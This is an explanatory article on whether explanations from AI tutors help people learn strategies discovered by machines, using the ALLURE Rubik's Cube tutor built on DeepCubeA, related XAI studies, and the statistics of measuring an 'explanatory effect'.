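# Do explanations from AI tutors help people learn strategies found by machines?

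## What counts as learning a strategy from a machine

Some computer programs find their own strategies for solving puzzles, playing games or making plans. They do this by searching through possible moves, by trial and error, or both. An AI tutor for such a strategy is software meant to teach it to people through animations, chat, written rules or demonstrations. Research on these tutors draws on education and on explainable AI (XAI), which aims to make an AI system's outputs or reasoning understandable to people. The practical question is whether the explanations help people follow the strategy, understand it and use it later without help.

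The Rubik's Cube is a convenient example. Each of its roughly 4.3 × 10^19 positions can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, and programs find solutions close to that length. Most people use many more moves. For one scramble, *Student Engagement in AI-Assisted Complex Problem Solving* (Vancore, Ocumpaugh and colleagues, 2025) lists 216 moves by a beginner's method, 111 by the layer-by-layer method and 21 by Kociemba's algorithm, which is meant for computers.

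### Four outcomes

Suppose that a program solves a scrambled cube in 20 moves and shows a learner how. Afterwards the learner might be able to do any of these things:

- copy the moves, turning a real cube in step with the screen;
- predict the program's next move when the display pauses;
- state the rule behind the moves, in words that another person could use;
- solve a new scramble alone, with the program switched off.

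A person can manage one of these and fail at the others. A learner can copy a solution with almost no grasp of the strategy, and ends up with a solved cube and a list of 20 turns that works only for that scramble. The shortest solution that Vancore and colleagues list, at 19 moves, is the scramble played backwards. It is useless as a lesson because nobody who picks up an unfamiliar cube knows which moves scrambled it.

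Predicting what a machine will do is a harder test, and researchers like it because it is easy to score, but it can mislead. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, showed people pictures of meals and asked what a simulated AI would decide about the fat content. In a separate experiment, participants made the decision themselves with the AI's advice. People predicting the AI's decisions preferred explanations that showed similar meals, while those making their own decisions preferred explanations that listed ingredients. The researchers suggest this is because a prediction task forces people to pay attention to the AI, while people making their own decisions can ignore it. The study was about decision support, not teaching, but a learner who can predict a program's moves may likewise never think to use them.

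Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, built a scale from 0 to 4 for grading stated rules. Their participants learned to win games with the structure of noughts and crosses, then wrote down why a move was good. "This move gives me a pair" earns level 1 because it correctly names one part of the strategy. Level 4 requires explaining that when a player has two pairs and the opponent is blocked, the opponent can stop only one of the two threats. Verbal answers can miss learning, because people acquire some skills through practice and cannot put them into words. They could also overstate learning, if someone recites the rule but loses track of it halfway through a game.

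The remaining outcome is solving a new problem alone, which researchers measure with an unaided test after the AI's help has ended. This is closest to what people ordinarily mean by having learned a strategy, but how much it proves depends on how new the problems are. Transfer means using what one has learned on problems that differ from those practised. In near transfer the problems differ slightly, as when Ai and colleagues rotated and flipped board positions between their first test and their last. In far transfer the subject and appearance change but the strategy stays the same. For example, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Explanations Do Not Suffice for Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, taught people to find a faulty part in an electrical circuit by choosing the test that splits the remaining possible faults roughly in half, and then tested them on water flow and on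 searching a list.

Far transfer is hard enough that experimenters sometimes rely on people failing to do it. The noughts-and-crosses team worried that participants would already know the game, so they disguised it as a contest for territories and resources on three islands, with the same winning lines. They expected the disguise to work because people tend to recall a helpful analogy only when the two problems look alike.

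Professional mathematicians also worry about the gap between getting a correct answer and understanding it. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) includes a declaration in which 25 Fields Medal winners argue that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding.

### Satisfaction and trust are something else

Many XAI studies ask people how they feel about the explanation instead of measuring any of the four outcomes. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) defines explanation satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system. Its satisfaction questionnaire and a companion one on trust are now common. *Features of Explainability* (2022) reprints a version of both, with items such as "The explanation of how the app works is satisfying" and "I like using the system for decision making". Learners can agree strongly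 with every item without making a move, so their answers don't show whether they can use the strategy.

Satisfaction ratings carry some information. When Hoffman and colleagues gave eight volunteers good and bad explanations of things like cruise control, the good ones averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00. But this was an easy test, because the bad explanations were sparse and partly wrong. Fluent but empty explanations are a harder test. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) found that empty and informative explanations were rated equally satisfying, although people's test results differed between the two.

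More trust is not always better, because people can over-trust a system, relying on it or on their own grasp of its advice more than accuracy warrants. In the meals experiment, participants caught the AI's mistakes more often when the explanation showed similar meals than when it listed ingredients, yet they trusted the ingredient lists more. A designer who went by the trust ratings would have picked the explanation that was worse for catching errors.

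### Strategies that a machine found

Most AI tutoring covers ordinary content, such as fractions or programming loops. Teachers already understand this material, textbooks explain it in several ways, and a competent adult can spot a wrong explanation. A machine-generated strategy is a way of choosing actions that an AI system found by search or learning, rather than one a teacher gave it. There may be no textbook that covers such a strategy and no expert who can check the tutor's explanation of it.

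*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes the difference with two overlapping sets, H for what humans know and M for what a machine knows. Ordinary tutoring covers only the overlap. The researchers looked for the part of M outside H in AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. They kept only ideas that contained information missing from human games and that a second AI system could learn. They then showed example positions to four top grandmasters, who afterwards found AlphaZero's moves more often.

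They also name three possible sources of superhuman play: raw computing power, new ways of reasoning over familiar knowledge, and knowledge that people lack. If a program plays well because it examines far more positions than a person can, there may be no strategy that a tutor could explain and a person could use, and a simple rule offered in its place would misdescribe how the program plays. Faithfulness, which teachers of fractions seldom have to worry about, is XAI researchers' term for how closely an explanation matches the strategy or computation that produced the machine's action.

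A strategy counts as machine-generated if a machine found it, even if people already knew it. *Solving the Rubik's Cube Without Human Knowledge (2018)* describes DeepCube, a solver that learned without imitating human solutions. In its solutions to 640 scrambled cubes, the 14 most frequent three-move sequences all had the form "do a, do b, undo a". This pattern lets a solver move a few pieces while leaving others alone. DeepCube also tended to pair up corner and edge pieces before placing them, as advanced human solvers do. Somebody could write both habits down as advice, so the cube is a fairly hopeful case for teaching.

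Experiments on ordinary content can still isolate one factor, such as whether learners do better with speech or text, but they cannot show that people can learn what a machine has discovered.

### Formats and comparison groups

An explanation, for present purposes, is anything shown to a learner beyond the correct action that is meant to convey why the action is correct or how to find it. Tutors present machine strategies in five main formats:

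- An animation plays the moves on a picture of the puzzle, often with controls to pause and rewind.
- A chat lets the learner ask questions and get answers in words.
- A written rule states the strategy in general terms. In noughts and crosses, one such rule is to move so that you have two open pairs and your opponent has none.
- A search tree lays out the moves that the program considered and the replies it expected.
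- A demonstration shows the machine's actions on an example without stating the rule behind them.

Demonstrations are a borderline case, since a long enough series of correct actions may reveal the rule by itself. Even explanations in words often don't state the strategy. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, reviewed evaluations of explainable systems and found that most explanations justified a single decision, so users had to work out the general method themselves.

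Whether a format works is a question about differences, so everything depends on what the other group of learners received.

| The comparison group gets | A higher score with explanations would mean | It would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: problems to attempt, with no answers | The tutor as a whole helps | Whether the answers alone did the work |
| The correct action only | Explanations add something to practice with answers | Whether the content mattered, or just the extra time and attention |
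| A placebic explanation, which has the form of a reason but tells the learner nothing new ("this is the best move") | The content matters | Whether either group beat plain practice |
| An explanation written by a person | The machine's wording teaches better than the person's | Whether either explanation beat plain practice |

Studies that include several of these groups can rule out more alternative accounts of a result. The circuit-fault experiment compared learners who worked from examples alone, learners who read text from a language model, and learners who read a short text by an expert. Placebic controls, which give learners a deliberately deficient explanation, used to be very rare. Mueller and colleagues found none in their review, so that older literature can seldom separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of having an explanation at all.

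The labels studies give their comparison groups are unreliable. Shymanski and colleagues' "no explanations" group saw the best answer and their own error after every practice problem, which puts them in the table's second row. Buçinca and colleagues' "no-AI" group received no recommendations. Gains over these two groups mean different things, even though both labels suggest that participants received nothing.

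### The explanatory effect

The group that studies the same examples and answers without explanations is the self-learning group. Comparing it with learners who also get explanations gives the explanatory effect:

$$E = \text{mean unaided score with explanations} - \text{mean unaided score of the self-learning group}$$

Ai and colleagues introduced this measure in the noughts-and-crosses study. They call a machine's explanation beneficial when E is above zero and harmful when it is below. Their later version, in the circuits study, requires the two groups to be separate random samples from the same population. Each group studies its material briefly, then attempts new problems "without further sight" of it. They treat a positive E, backed by suitable statistics, as a minimum requirement for what the computer scientist Donald Michie called ultra-strong machine learning, meaning a system that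 can teach people what it has learned.

An invented example shows why the word "unaided" matters. Two groups take a test of ten puzzles, practise on ten more, and then take a final test of another ten without help. During practice, both groups see the correct move after each attempt, but only one has an on-screen tutor that explains which subgoal to aim for next. The average scores are as follows.

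| | First test | Practice | Final unaided test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-learning group | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Group with explanations | 4 | 8 | 6 |

During practice, the explanations help people solve three more puzzles out of ten. On the final test, both groups score 6, so E = 6 − 6 = 0, and the explained group does no better than the self-learning group, which practised with the answers. A study without a self-learning group would have missed this, because the explained group improved from 4 to 6 and it would be natural to credit the tutor. If the explained group had scored 5 on the final test, E would be −1, and the explanations would have done harm even though the group improved.

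### How small a difference a study can detect

Real groups vary, so an observed E of zero may hide a true effect that the study was too small to find. Researchers usually express the size of an effect as a standardized difference, d, which is the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. For a two-group study, a rule of thumb gives the smallest d that it can reliably detect:

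$$d = 2.8 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_2}}$$

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of learners in the two groups. The square root is the standard error of the difference, in units of the standard deviation. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, a difference is significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For 80% of studies to get a significant result, the true difference has to be 0.84 standard errors above that threshold, and 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8.

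The pilot by Vancore and colleagues had no comparison group, but splitting the 31 students who tried its Rubik's Cube tutor, ALLURE, would give groups of 15 and 16. For groups of that size, the formula gives 2.8 × √(1/15 + 1/16) ≈ 2.8 × 0.36 ≈ 1.0 standard deviation. That is a very large effect for teaching. With normally distributed scores, the average learner with explanations would outscore about 84% of the self-learning group. If scores in the invented example had a standard deviation of two puzzles, a study of this size could reliably detect only a gap of at least two puzzles out of ten.

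Mueller and colleagues report that evaluations with college students typically had about 20 participants. Two groups of 10 can detect only effects of about d = 1.25 or larger. With 63 people per group, as in Shymanski and colleagues' study, that threshold falls to 0.5. Detecting an effect of 0.2, which might well be worth having from a cheap tutor, takes about 390 learners per group.

Small studies can also exaggerate benefits. With groups of 15 and 16 learners, a difference must reach about 0.7 standard deviations to be significant. If the true effect is 0.3, any study of this size that finds a significant benefit will report more than twice the true effect. Testing learners before the teaching helps because it lets researchers adjust for much of the existing variation between them. If first and final scores correlate at 0.7, the difference that groups of this size can reliably detect falls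 from about 1.0 standard deviations to about 0.7.

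## How a Rubik's Cube tutor turns a solver's moves into animations and chat

ALLURE, the Rubik's Cube tutor that Vancore and colleagues piloted, comes closer than most educational software to teaching a strategy that a machine found. Researchers at the University of South Carolina built it on DeepCubeA, a program that solves the cube. They extract rules from DeepCubeA's solutions and present them to learners through an animated cube and a chatbot named ALLY. Lakkaraju, Hassan and colleagues (2022), in *ALLURE*, describe it as the first tool, to their knowledge, that both learns to solve the cube and explains its solutions to people.

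### The solver

DeepCubeA is the successor to DeepCube, and it too learned without human solutions to imitate. It combines a neural network with a search procedure called A*. The network takes a cube position and estimates how many turns away the goal is, and A* uses those estimates to decide which positions to explore next. In the notation of *Self-Supervision is All You Need for Solving Rubik's Cube* (2021), each position x gets a score:

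$$f(x) = g(x) + h(x)$$

Here g(x) is the number of turns already made, and h(x) is the network's estimate of the number remaining. The search explores the position with the lowest score first. A position six turns in with an estimated nine to go scores 15, so the search explores it before one four turns in with an estimated 13 to go, which scores 17.

DeepCubeA solved all 1,000 cubes in one test and used the fewest possible moves on 60.3% of them, according to Inquirer Technology's *For the first time, AI solves Rubik's Cube with no human help* (2019). It typically needs about 20 moves, while the fastest people need about 50. Lab Manager's *Researchers' Deep Learning Algorithm Solves Rubik's Cube Faster Than Any Human* (2019) reported that Pierre Baldi, the senior researcher on the project, guessed from this gap that the program's reasoning is completely different from a person's. He may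 be right, though raw computing power could account for some of the gap.

DeepCubeA's output is a poor lesson. A solution is a list of moves such as R, U', F2, in which each letter names a face (right, up, front and so on), an apostrophe means a counterclockwise quarter turn and a 2 means a half turn. Agostinelli, Mavalankar and colleagues (2021) accept in *Designing Children's New Learning Partner* that DeepCubeA is useful for solving problems but not for helping someone else learn to solve them. If a learner wants to know why the program turned the right face, the best available answer is that the turn led to a position with a better score.

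People who teach the cube instead break the solution into subgoals and give the learner a few short move sequences for reaching each one. The South Carolina group tried to get the same kind of structure from DeepCubeA. In their 2021 design, students would also propose subgoals, and the program would report which ones it could reach. A year later, Lakkaraju and colleagues still listed this two-way collaboration as future work.

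### From solutions to subgoals

ALLURE represents a subgoal as a partly specified cube, with grey stickers where any colour is allowed. Learners work on the white cross, the usual first step for beginners, in which the four white edge pieces surround the white centre and match the colours of the side faces. This subgoal is much smaller than the full puzzle because only four pieces matter, and they can be arranged in 12 × 11 × 10 × 9 × 2⁴ = 190,080 ways.

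The original DeepCubeA could only find moves that led to a fully solved cube. Lakkaraju and colleagues therefore trained a version that can find moves to any valid pattern, including one that is mostly grey. They used hindsight experience replay, which makes a failed attempt useful for training by treating the position where it ended as the goal.

In the worked example, the white-orange edge piece is the only part of the cross out of place, and the solution is D', F', R, F. Suppose that white is on top and the piece sits directly below its proper place on the right face, with its white sticker facing outwards. D' slides the piece to the front, F' moves it to the edge between the front and right faces, and R carries it up with white on top. A half turn of the right face would have brought it up the wrong way round. F' also knocks a finished piece out of the cross, so the final F puts that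 piece back. The last three moves have the "do a, do b, undo a" form that was so common in DeepCube's solutions.

One explained example is still not a strategy, because the learner also needs to know when to use these moves. ALLURE gets the conditions from inductive logic programming (ILP), a kind of machine learning that produces readable logical rules from examples. As Vancore and colleagues describe it, the method builds a graph in which the nodes are subgoals and the arrows are move sequences:

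1. The graph starts with a single node, the goal.
2. DeepCubeA finds paths to that goal from many different cube positions.
3. The program groups the positions by their paths, taking the cube's symmetry into account.
4. ILP takes the group closest to the goal and looks for a rule that is true of the positions in it and false of the others.
5. That rule becomes a new subgoal, connected to the old one by the moves that lead there.
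6. The process repeats until the subgoals cover every possible position.

For the worked example, such a rule might read: "Three cross pieces are in place, and the fourth is directly below its place with white facing outwards." It does not mention orange, so it also applies to the other three sides. ILP suits the cube partly because it can express relations like "directly below". The researchers can also narrow the search for a rule by supplying background facts, such as that a sticker cannot be in two places at once.

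A learner with the finished graph would find the rule that fits their cube, make the moves attached to that rule, and repeat. In principle this works from any scramble, unlike a list of 20 turns.

The group demonstrated the method on the Towers of Hanoi, a much smaller puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In *Explainable Pathfinding for Inscrutable Planners with Inductive Logic Programming*, Agostinelli, Panta and colleagues (2022) used three disks, which gives 27 possible states. A simple search program supplied the solutions in place of DeepCubeA. The researchers used ILP to turn the solutions into a graph with 15 nodes, which they compressed to 12 nodes and then to a summary with three nodes, all about where the largest disk is. They mention the Rubik's Cube only as a possible extension.

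A person could remember three rules about the largest disk. It is less clear whether the graph for the white cross is as manageable, because Vancore and colleagues don't report how many subgoals it contains. The Hanoi study measured a graph's simplicity by the total length of its move sequences, which the method tries to keep low. That total is reasonable for a program to minimize, but it ignores how hard the conditions are to recognize. A four-move sequence with an obvious trigger may be easier to learn than a two-move sequence that requires checking six stickers on hidden faces.

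The graph also raises the question of faithfulness, because DeepCubeA does not use subgoals when it solves a cube. The graph is a second strategy that another program built from DeepCubeA's solutions. Following its subgoals one at a time will often take more moves than DeepCubeA would. An explanation based on the graph can therefore describe the graph accurately and still reveal little about how DeepCubeA chooses its moves. This may well be a good trade-off for teaching, but learners aren't getting the strategy behind the 20-move solutions. The machine contributed the routes to the white cross, which was itself a human idea.

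### Nine scenarios and a chatbot

The developers still had to turn the rules into something a student could use. Bradley and colleagues (2022) report in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) User Interface Design for Solving a Rubik's Cube* that users could not make sense of the program's internal logic when it was first passed straight to the interface. They wrote a chatbot explanation for each macro-action, a sequence of moves that the program treats as a single step, and showed the moves on a virtual cube. They covered only some of the program's solutions, hoping that learners would apply what they had learned to the rest.

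In the version that Vancore and colleagues tested, the screen has three parts. The left part is a tutorial with nine scenarios, each a task with a simple goal that takes a few moves to reach. An animation shows the solution step by step, and the student can go forwards or rewind. The middle part is the virtual cube, with a reset button and a mirror function that shows its hidden faces. On the right, ALLY gives instructions in words to go with the animation.

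The 2022 version of ALLY that Lakkaraju and colleagues describe fitted each logical rule into a prewritten sentence template rather than using a large language model. The designers planned different templates for different moods, so that a frustrated student would see different wording. One advantage of templates for this kind of teaching is that the text can't easily depart from the rule behind it. The disadvantage is that a template can only restate what the rule contains, so the chatbot can't explain why F' has to come before R if the rule doesn't record the reason.

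The tutor's intended audience has varied. The early design was for children, and *Trust and ethical considerations in a multi-modal, explainable AI-driven chatbot tutoring system* describes privacy and abusive-language safeguards for high school students. The participants in the 2025 pilot were university students.

### The early user studies

In *AI-Driven User Interface Design for Solving a Rubik's Cube*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2022) tested usability with ten users and drew lessons about keeping people engaged. A test like this can reveal that a button is confusing or that people ignore the chat panel, but it can't show that anyone learned a strategy.

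A later study, *Designing XAI Chatbots to Enhance Self-Efficacy in Youth in Pathfinding Problem Domains* (Lookingbill, Fu and colleagues, 2025), looked at self-efficacy, which is a person's belief in their ability to succeed at something. The researchers interviewed young people, watched them use ALLURE and asked them to think aloud. They also used personas, which are profiles of typical users with different motivations and ways of thinking. They concluded that the chatbot raised self-efficacy, though not for everyone. This matters because someone who expects to fail at the cube will probably stop trying. But higher self-efficacy doesn't necessarily mean greater ability, and interviews and observation alone cannot establish that the explanations caused the change.

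### The 2025 pilot

The pilot that Vancore and colleagues published in November 2025 is the most detailed account of people using ALLURE. The 31 students used the system for between 30 minutes and two hours, and took a mental rotation test before and after. In this kind of test, people look at a drawing of a three-dimensional object and pick out the same object from a set of rotated ones. ALLURE encouraged the students to do at least one practice task, then gave them two challenge tasks, in which they had to make the white cross from a simple scramble and a harder one.

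Most students made little use of the tutorial. On average, they did 1.45 practice tasks, out of nine scenarios, and some did none. They started an average of 1.94 challenge tasks and completed 1.06. The average student made 87% of their moves outside any AI-guided task, turning a virtual cube on their own. Another 11% were in challenge tasks and 2% in practice tasks.

The average mental rotation score rose from 0.58 to 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. People often do slightly better on a test the second time because they know what to expect.

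Vancore and colleagues then used a clustering algorithm to group students with similar patterns of activity. They called the three groups Challengers, Explorers and Emerging Strategists. The published averages are in standardized units but are easy to convert back. Readers can also use them to calculate the group sizes, because standardized scores average zero across all 31 students.

| | Challengers | Explorers | Emerging Strategists |
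|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 6 | 8 | 17 |
| Practice tasks done | 1.5 | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| Challenge tasks completed | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| Cube moves | 163 | 108 | 110 |
| Share of moves in challenge tasks | 46% | 7% | 1% |
| Share of moves outside any task | 52% | 87% | 99% |
| Normalized gain in mental rotation | 0.50 | −0.01 | 0.10 |

The normalized gain is a student's improvement as a share of the possible improvement. A student who goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has gained 0.2 of the available 0.4, so the normalized gain is 0.5. For students whose scores fell, it is the loss as a share of the first score.

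The Explorers used the animated practice tasks most, and on average they gained nothing in mental rotation. The Challengers, who made nearly half their moves in challenge tasks, gained 0.51 more than the Explorers, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.96 (these limits are from the results table; the running text misprints the lower one as −0.04). The interval only just excludes zero, and the comparison is between about six students and about eight. As a rule of thumb, comparing groups that small can reliably detect only effects of about 1.5 standard deviations or more.

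This result can be read in two ways, and the data don't support either very well. The students who saw the most explanations improved least, which may mean that the explanations didn't help. Vancore and colleagues offer a reading more favourable to ALLURE and suggest that time spent on hard, AI-guided puzzles helped the Challengers.

Students put themselves into these groups by choosing what to do, which makes the groups hard to compare. The Challengers may have skipped most of the practice because they already felt capable. They rated themselves higher than the Explorers did on complex problem solving, although they were less inclined to say they were willing to learn challenging things. They also made about 50% more moves than either other group. Any of these differences might go along with a larger gain in mental rotation, regardless of what ALLURE showed the Challengers. Adjusting for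 the first test score, as one analysis did, removes only part of this problem.

The activity measures also poorly indicate who received an explanation. None of the eight measures used to form the groups counts chat messages or animations watched. Students could also look at DeepCubeA's solutions during challenge tasks, so a Challenger may have studied several of them or none.

The choice of outcome matters even more, because mental rotation is a general spatial skill. A student could improve at it by turning a cube at random for an hour, or could learn the rule for inserting a cross piece perfectly without improving at it. The Explorers look rather good on the one measure that involves solving anything. They completed as many challenge tasks as the Challengers did, and the averages suggest that they needed about 8 moves in those tasks, compared with 75 for the Challengers. Practice may have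 taught them efficient sequences, as Vancore and colleagues think possible, or they may have copied the solutions that ALLURE offered. The students were not tested on a new scramble with the tutor switched off, which would have separated these possibilities.

The Emerging Strategists were more than half of the sample, and they barely used the tutor. Vancore and colleagues suspect overconfidence, because this group rated its problem-solving ability highly and completed almost no challenges. The comparison with the Explorers gives this explanation some support, but the comparison with the Challengers gives very little. The estimated probability that the Emerging Strategists rated themselves higher than the Challengers did is only 71%, below the 85% minimum the researchers had set for calling a difference possible. It's also possible that these students found the tutorial dull or didn't notice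 it.

The pilot's main limitation is that every student had access to the same version of ALLURE. No group learned without it, so the pilot can't measure the effect of its explanations or rule one out. In their 2021 design, Agostinelli and colleagues had already proposed testing about twenty students before and after they used the system, with no comparison group. That is normal for a prototype, and Vancore and colleagues present their results as preliminary.

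### A controlled test of another cube tutor

No controlled study of ALLURE appears to have been published by early December 2026. Some of the group's later work has focused on getting programs to solve puzzles. For example, *Inductive Logic Programming for Heuristic Search* (Panta, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025) used ILP to learn rules that guide a search program and measured how many puzzles the program solved.

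A controlled trial of a cube tutor is feasible, though. Ren, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Rubikon*, randomly assigned 36 novices to three groups of 12 and gave them 45 minutes to learn the first layer of the cube. One group watched a popular video tutorial and used an ordinary cube. Another watched the same video but used a cube covered in markers, which a camera turned into a coloured cube on a screen. The third used Rubikon, a tutor that runs on the same camera set-up. Because the colours exist only on the screen, Rubikon can instantly change the puzzle to the situation a learner finds difficult. It also responds to learners' moves and offers three levels of hints, from highlighting a piece to showing each turn with an arrow.

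Everyone then worked on the same three cube problems, with two and a half minutes for each. The Rubikon group scored 3.8 points more, out of 16, than the group with the ordinary cube and 2.9 more than the group with the video and the on-screen cube. These figures adjust for scores on a first test and for the time people took on the final one. The second adjustment is questionable, because better teaching could make people faster. Still, this study tested people on solving the cube, which the ALLURE pilot did not do.

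Rubikon teaches a standard human method, not a machine's strategy. The study also doesn't isolate the effect of explanations, because the video groups got a full explanation too. The largest difference Ren and colleagues found in how people learned was in practice. Rubikon users worked on about three more of the 11 skills in the first layer and spent more of their effort on the hard ones. People with videos often got stuck because they couldn't get their own cube into the position on the screen or didn't want to undo what they had finished. ALLURE's virtual cube and ready-made scenarios could make practice easier in the same way. If an ALLURE group did better than a video group, easier practice might therefore be the reason, rather than the subgoals or the chatbot's explanations.

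## Three views of what explanations do for learners

Researchers disagree about how much explanations help people learn from a tutor like ALLURE. On the teaching view, people acquire a machine's skill through explanations. On the practice view, they learn mostly through practice, feedback and watching. On the reassurance view, explanations mainly leave people satisfied, which is easy to mistake for learning. Few researchers hold any of these views in a pure form.

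### The teaching view

Donald Michie gave this view its standard in 1988 by proposing three grades of machine learning. A program meets the weak standard if its predictions improve with more data. It meets the strong standard if it also expresses what it has learned in symbols, such as logical rules. To meet the ultra-strong standard, it must also teach people what it has learned, and they must then do better than people who studied the same data on their own. The definition therefore requires a self-learning group for comparison, and a program can't qualify just by producing rules that look readable. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) lists interpretable conclusions among the themes that remain central to AI for science, though these alone would meet only the strong standard.

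Michie wanted machines to teach people things that nobody knew. In *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, a report for the US Army, Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988) proposed software that would tutor experts in subjects too complex for anyone to master unaided. They also thought it dangerous to automate work such as air-traffic control with rules that people could not read. Agostinelli (2021) makes a similar case in *Why it's important that AI learns to teach people*, with protein folding as one example. A program that predicts folding well would be far more useful if researchers could also learn some biology from it.

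The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Machines find strategies that people don't have.
2. Some of these strategies can be put into words short enough for a person to remember and use.
3. A person who learns such a rule from an explanation can apply it to new problems.
4. Most people would take much longer to find the rule from examples, or would never find it.
5. So a good explanation should leave people more capable than the same examples would without it.

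The second premise is the doubtful one. Agostinelli supports it with the Rubik's Cube, which people can solve with easily remembered step-by-step guides despite its vast number of arrangements. But people wrote those guides, and the methods in them take many more moves than a machine needs. The example shows that a huge puzzle can have a short usable strategy, but not that the machine's own strategy is short.

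A game with 30 million positions and two possible moves in each has 2^30,000,000 possible strategies. With a vocabulary of 16,384 (2^14) words, there are only 2^1,400 different 100-word texts, so almost none of these strategies can be described in 100 words. Machines don't pick their strategies at random, and good play in a real game has plenty of regularity. But a short rule exists only if the game's structure allows one, and researchers have to find out case by case whether it does.

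Michie and Hayes-Michie studied this question in one chess endgame, queen against two bishops. A computer had worked out the best move in every position, and the longest win took 71 moves. The endgame scholar John Roycroft sent those moves to 13 chess masters and analysts and asked them to describe the main features of the play. Only three replied. One divided the win into freeing the king (10 moves), squeezing the enemy pieces (33) and herding them towards a corner (28). This summary is short and memorable, but a player couldn't work out from it where to put the queen.

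Another of the three doubted that the computer's manoeuvres followed any organized pattern, and wrote, "To teach, we shall devise patterns, real or imaginary." The same master also defended the teaching view well, arguing that players need only a procedure that wins, even if it takes longer than the shortest win. *Explainable Pathfinding for Inscrutable Planners with Inductive Logic Programming* takes a similar position, that in many domains an understandable explanation matters more than the best path. The teaching view is much easier to defend in this form, although it makes the explanations somewhat less faithful.

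A rule also has to be easy enough to apply. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) describes Michie's idea of a "human window", the class of programs that require little enough memory and calculation for people to understand them. The endgame database falls outside the window because nobody can memorize about 30 million positions. A program that searches ahead needs little more than the rules of chess, but it also falls outside the window because nobody can calculate 71 moves ahead. Ai and colleagues developed this idea into the cognitive window, which sets limits on a rule's complexity and on the effort of applying it. They expect explanations outside those limits to do harm.

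New concepts can bring a strategy inside the window. Michie and Hayes-Michie describe a program called CIGOL that learned which chess positions are illegal. From two examples of kings standing too close together, it formed a new relation that held between ranks 4 and 5 and between ranks 5 and 6. It labelled the relation "p39" and prompted the user for a name, and the user typed "adjacent". One short rule using that word can replace a long list of positions. The concept of a "pair" helps in the same way in noughts and crosses, since a player who can count pairs has less need to look several moves ahead.

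### The practice view

Michie also provided some of the best support for the opposing view. The same report for the Army argues that experts are usually wrong to think they can state the rules they use, and that the more complex a skill is, the less of it can be put into words. Experts train apprentices mainly through a carefully graded series of examples.

Psychologists distinguish explicit knowledge, which a person can inspect and pass on in words, from implicit knowledge, which builds up through practice and works largely automatically. If skilled play is mostly implicit, a tutor that states a rule gives learners the wrong kind of knowledge. Ai and colleagues, who are broadly on the teaching side, cite several studies in which learners often gained nothing from verbal information when they had no specific problem in front of them. They also cite research in which people learned cognitive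 tasks very well by combining practice with verbal explanations.

The practice view needs an account of what makes practice work, because people can repeat a mistake for years. Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022) argue in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies* that experience teaches well only when feedback is valid, reliable and prompt. In investing or college admissions, feedback often lacks these qualities. Someone may wait years to learn how a decision turned out, and the outcome is weak evidence of whether the reasoning was sound.

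Their answer, developed with the psychologist Falk Lieder, is a tutor that gives feedback on how people plan. Learners choose a route through a web of locations, each hiding a reward, and pay a small fee to uncover a reward before they move. Their clicks reveal what they consider and in what order. A program has already calculated Q(b, c), the expected long-run value of making click c when the learner's current information is b. After each click, the tutor calculates how much worse it was than the best one available:

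$$\text{loss}(b, c) = \max_{c'} Q(b, c') - Q(b, c)$$

Suppose the best click is worth 30 points and the learner's click is worth 22. The loss is 8, and the learner waits briefly while the tutor highlights the better click. Because this penalty comes right after the mistaken step, the learner can see which part of the planning went wrong, which someone told only "you should have gone left" would have to work out.

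This method mostly does without words, but it still explains something, since an explanation need not be verbal. Highlighting the better planning step conveys how to find a good route. The practice view is therefore best read as a claim about stating rules, and a tutor can follow it while still showing learners how to think.

Callaway and colleagues also criticize verbal instruction. They note that lessons in logic, probability and expected utility have had limited success, and they blame the content, because working out the expected value of every option takes too long to be a good strategy in a complicated situation. Someone could agree with this and still expect people to benefit from being taught a better strategy in words. The machine's strategy for the researchers' main task begins with looking at the possible final destinations, which is easy to say in a sentence. For the practice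 view to hold here, people would have to understand that sentence and still fail to plan that way.

A chapter in *Intelligent Systems* accepts that experts largely can't describe their trained skills, but reports that machine learning can recover readable models of those skills from records of behaviour. If so, an expert's inability to describe a skill is only weak evidence that nobody can explain it.

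### The reassurance view

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) argue in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* that almost any coherent explanation will please people more than no explanation. They suggest that people like an agent that communicates often, and that speakers seem credible when they are willing to discuss a subject, even without a logical argument. Beginners are especially vulnerable to this because they don't yet know enough to tell a good explanation from an empty one.

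If people are more satisfied with empty explanations than with none, a new tutor will probably get higher satisfaction ratings than a silent version even if its explanations are worthless. This is why Shymanski and colleagues want researchers to use empty, or "placebic", explanations as a baseline. Their own chess experiment did not find this difference in satisfaction, though.

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, give a different reason for doubt, which applies even to excellent explanations. People learn from information only if they think about it. An AI system that recommends an answer and then explains it removes the main reason to read the explanation, since the person can take the answer without it. In one of the earlier navigation studies they drew on, people whose map showed only their location found their way as well as people who also got arrows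 for each turn, and they learned more from the trip.

Better writing would improve empty explanations, but it wouldn't help when people don't read good ones. To get people to read them, Gajos and Mamykina propose giving the explanation without the recommendation. For example, a person choosing the meal with more fat would read that avocados are a significant source of fat, and would have to work out the answer from that. ALLURE's animations, by contrast, show every turn, so a learner can click through to the white cross without reading the chatbot's text.

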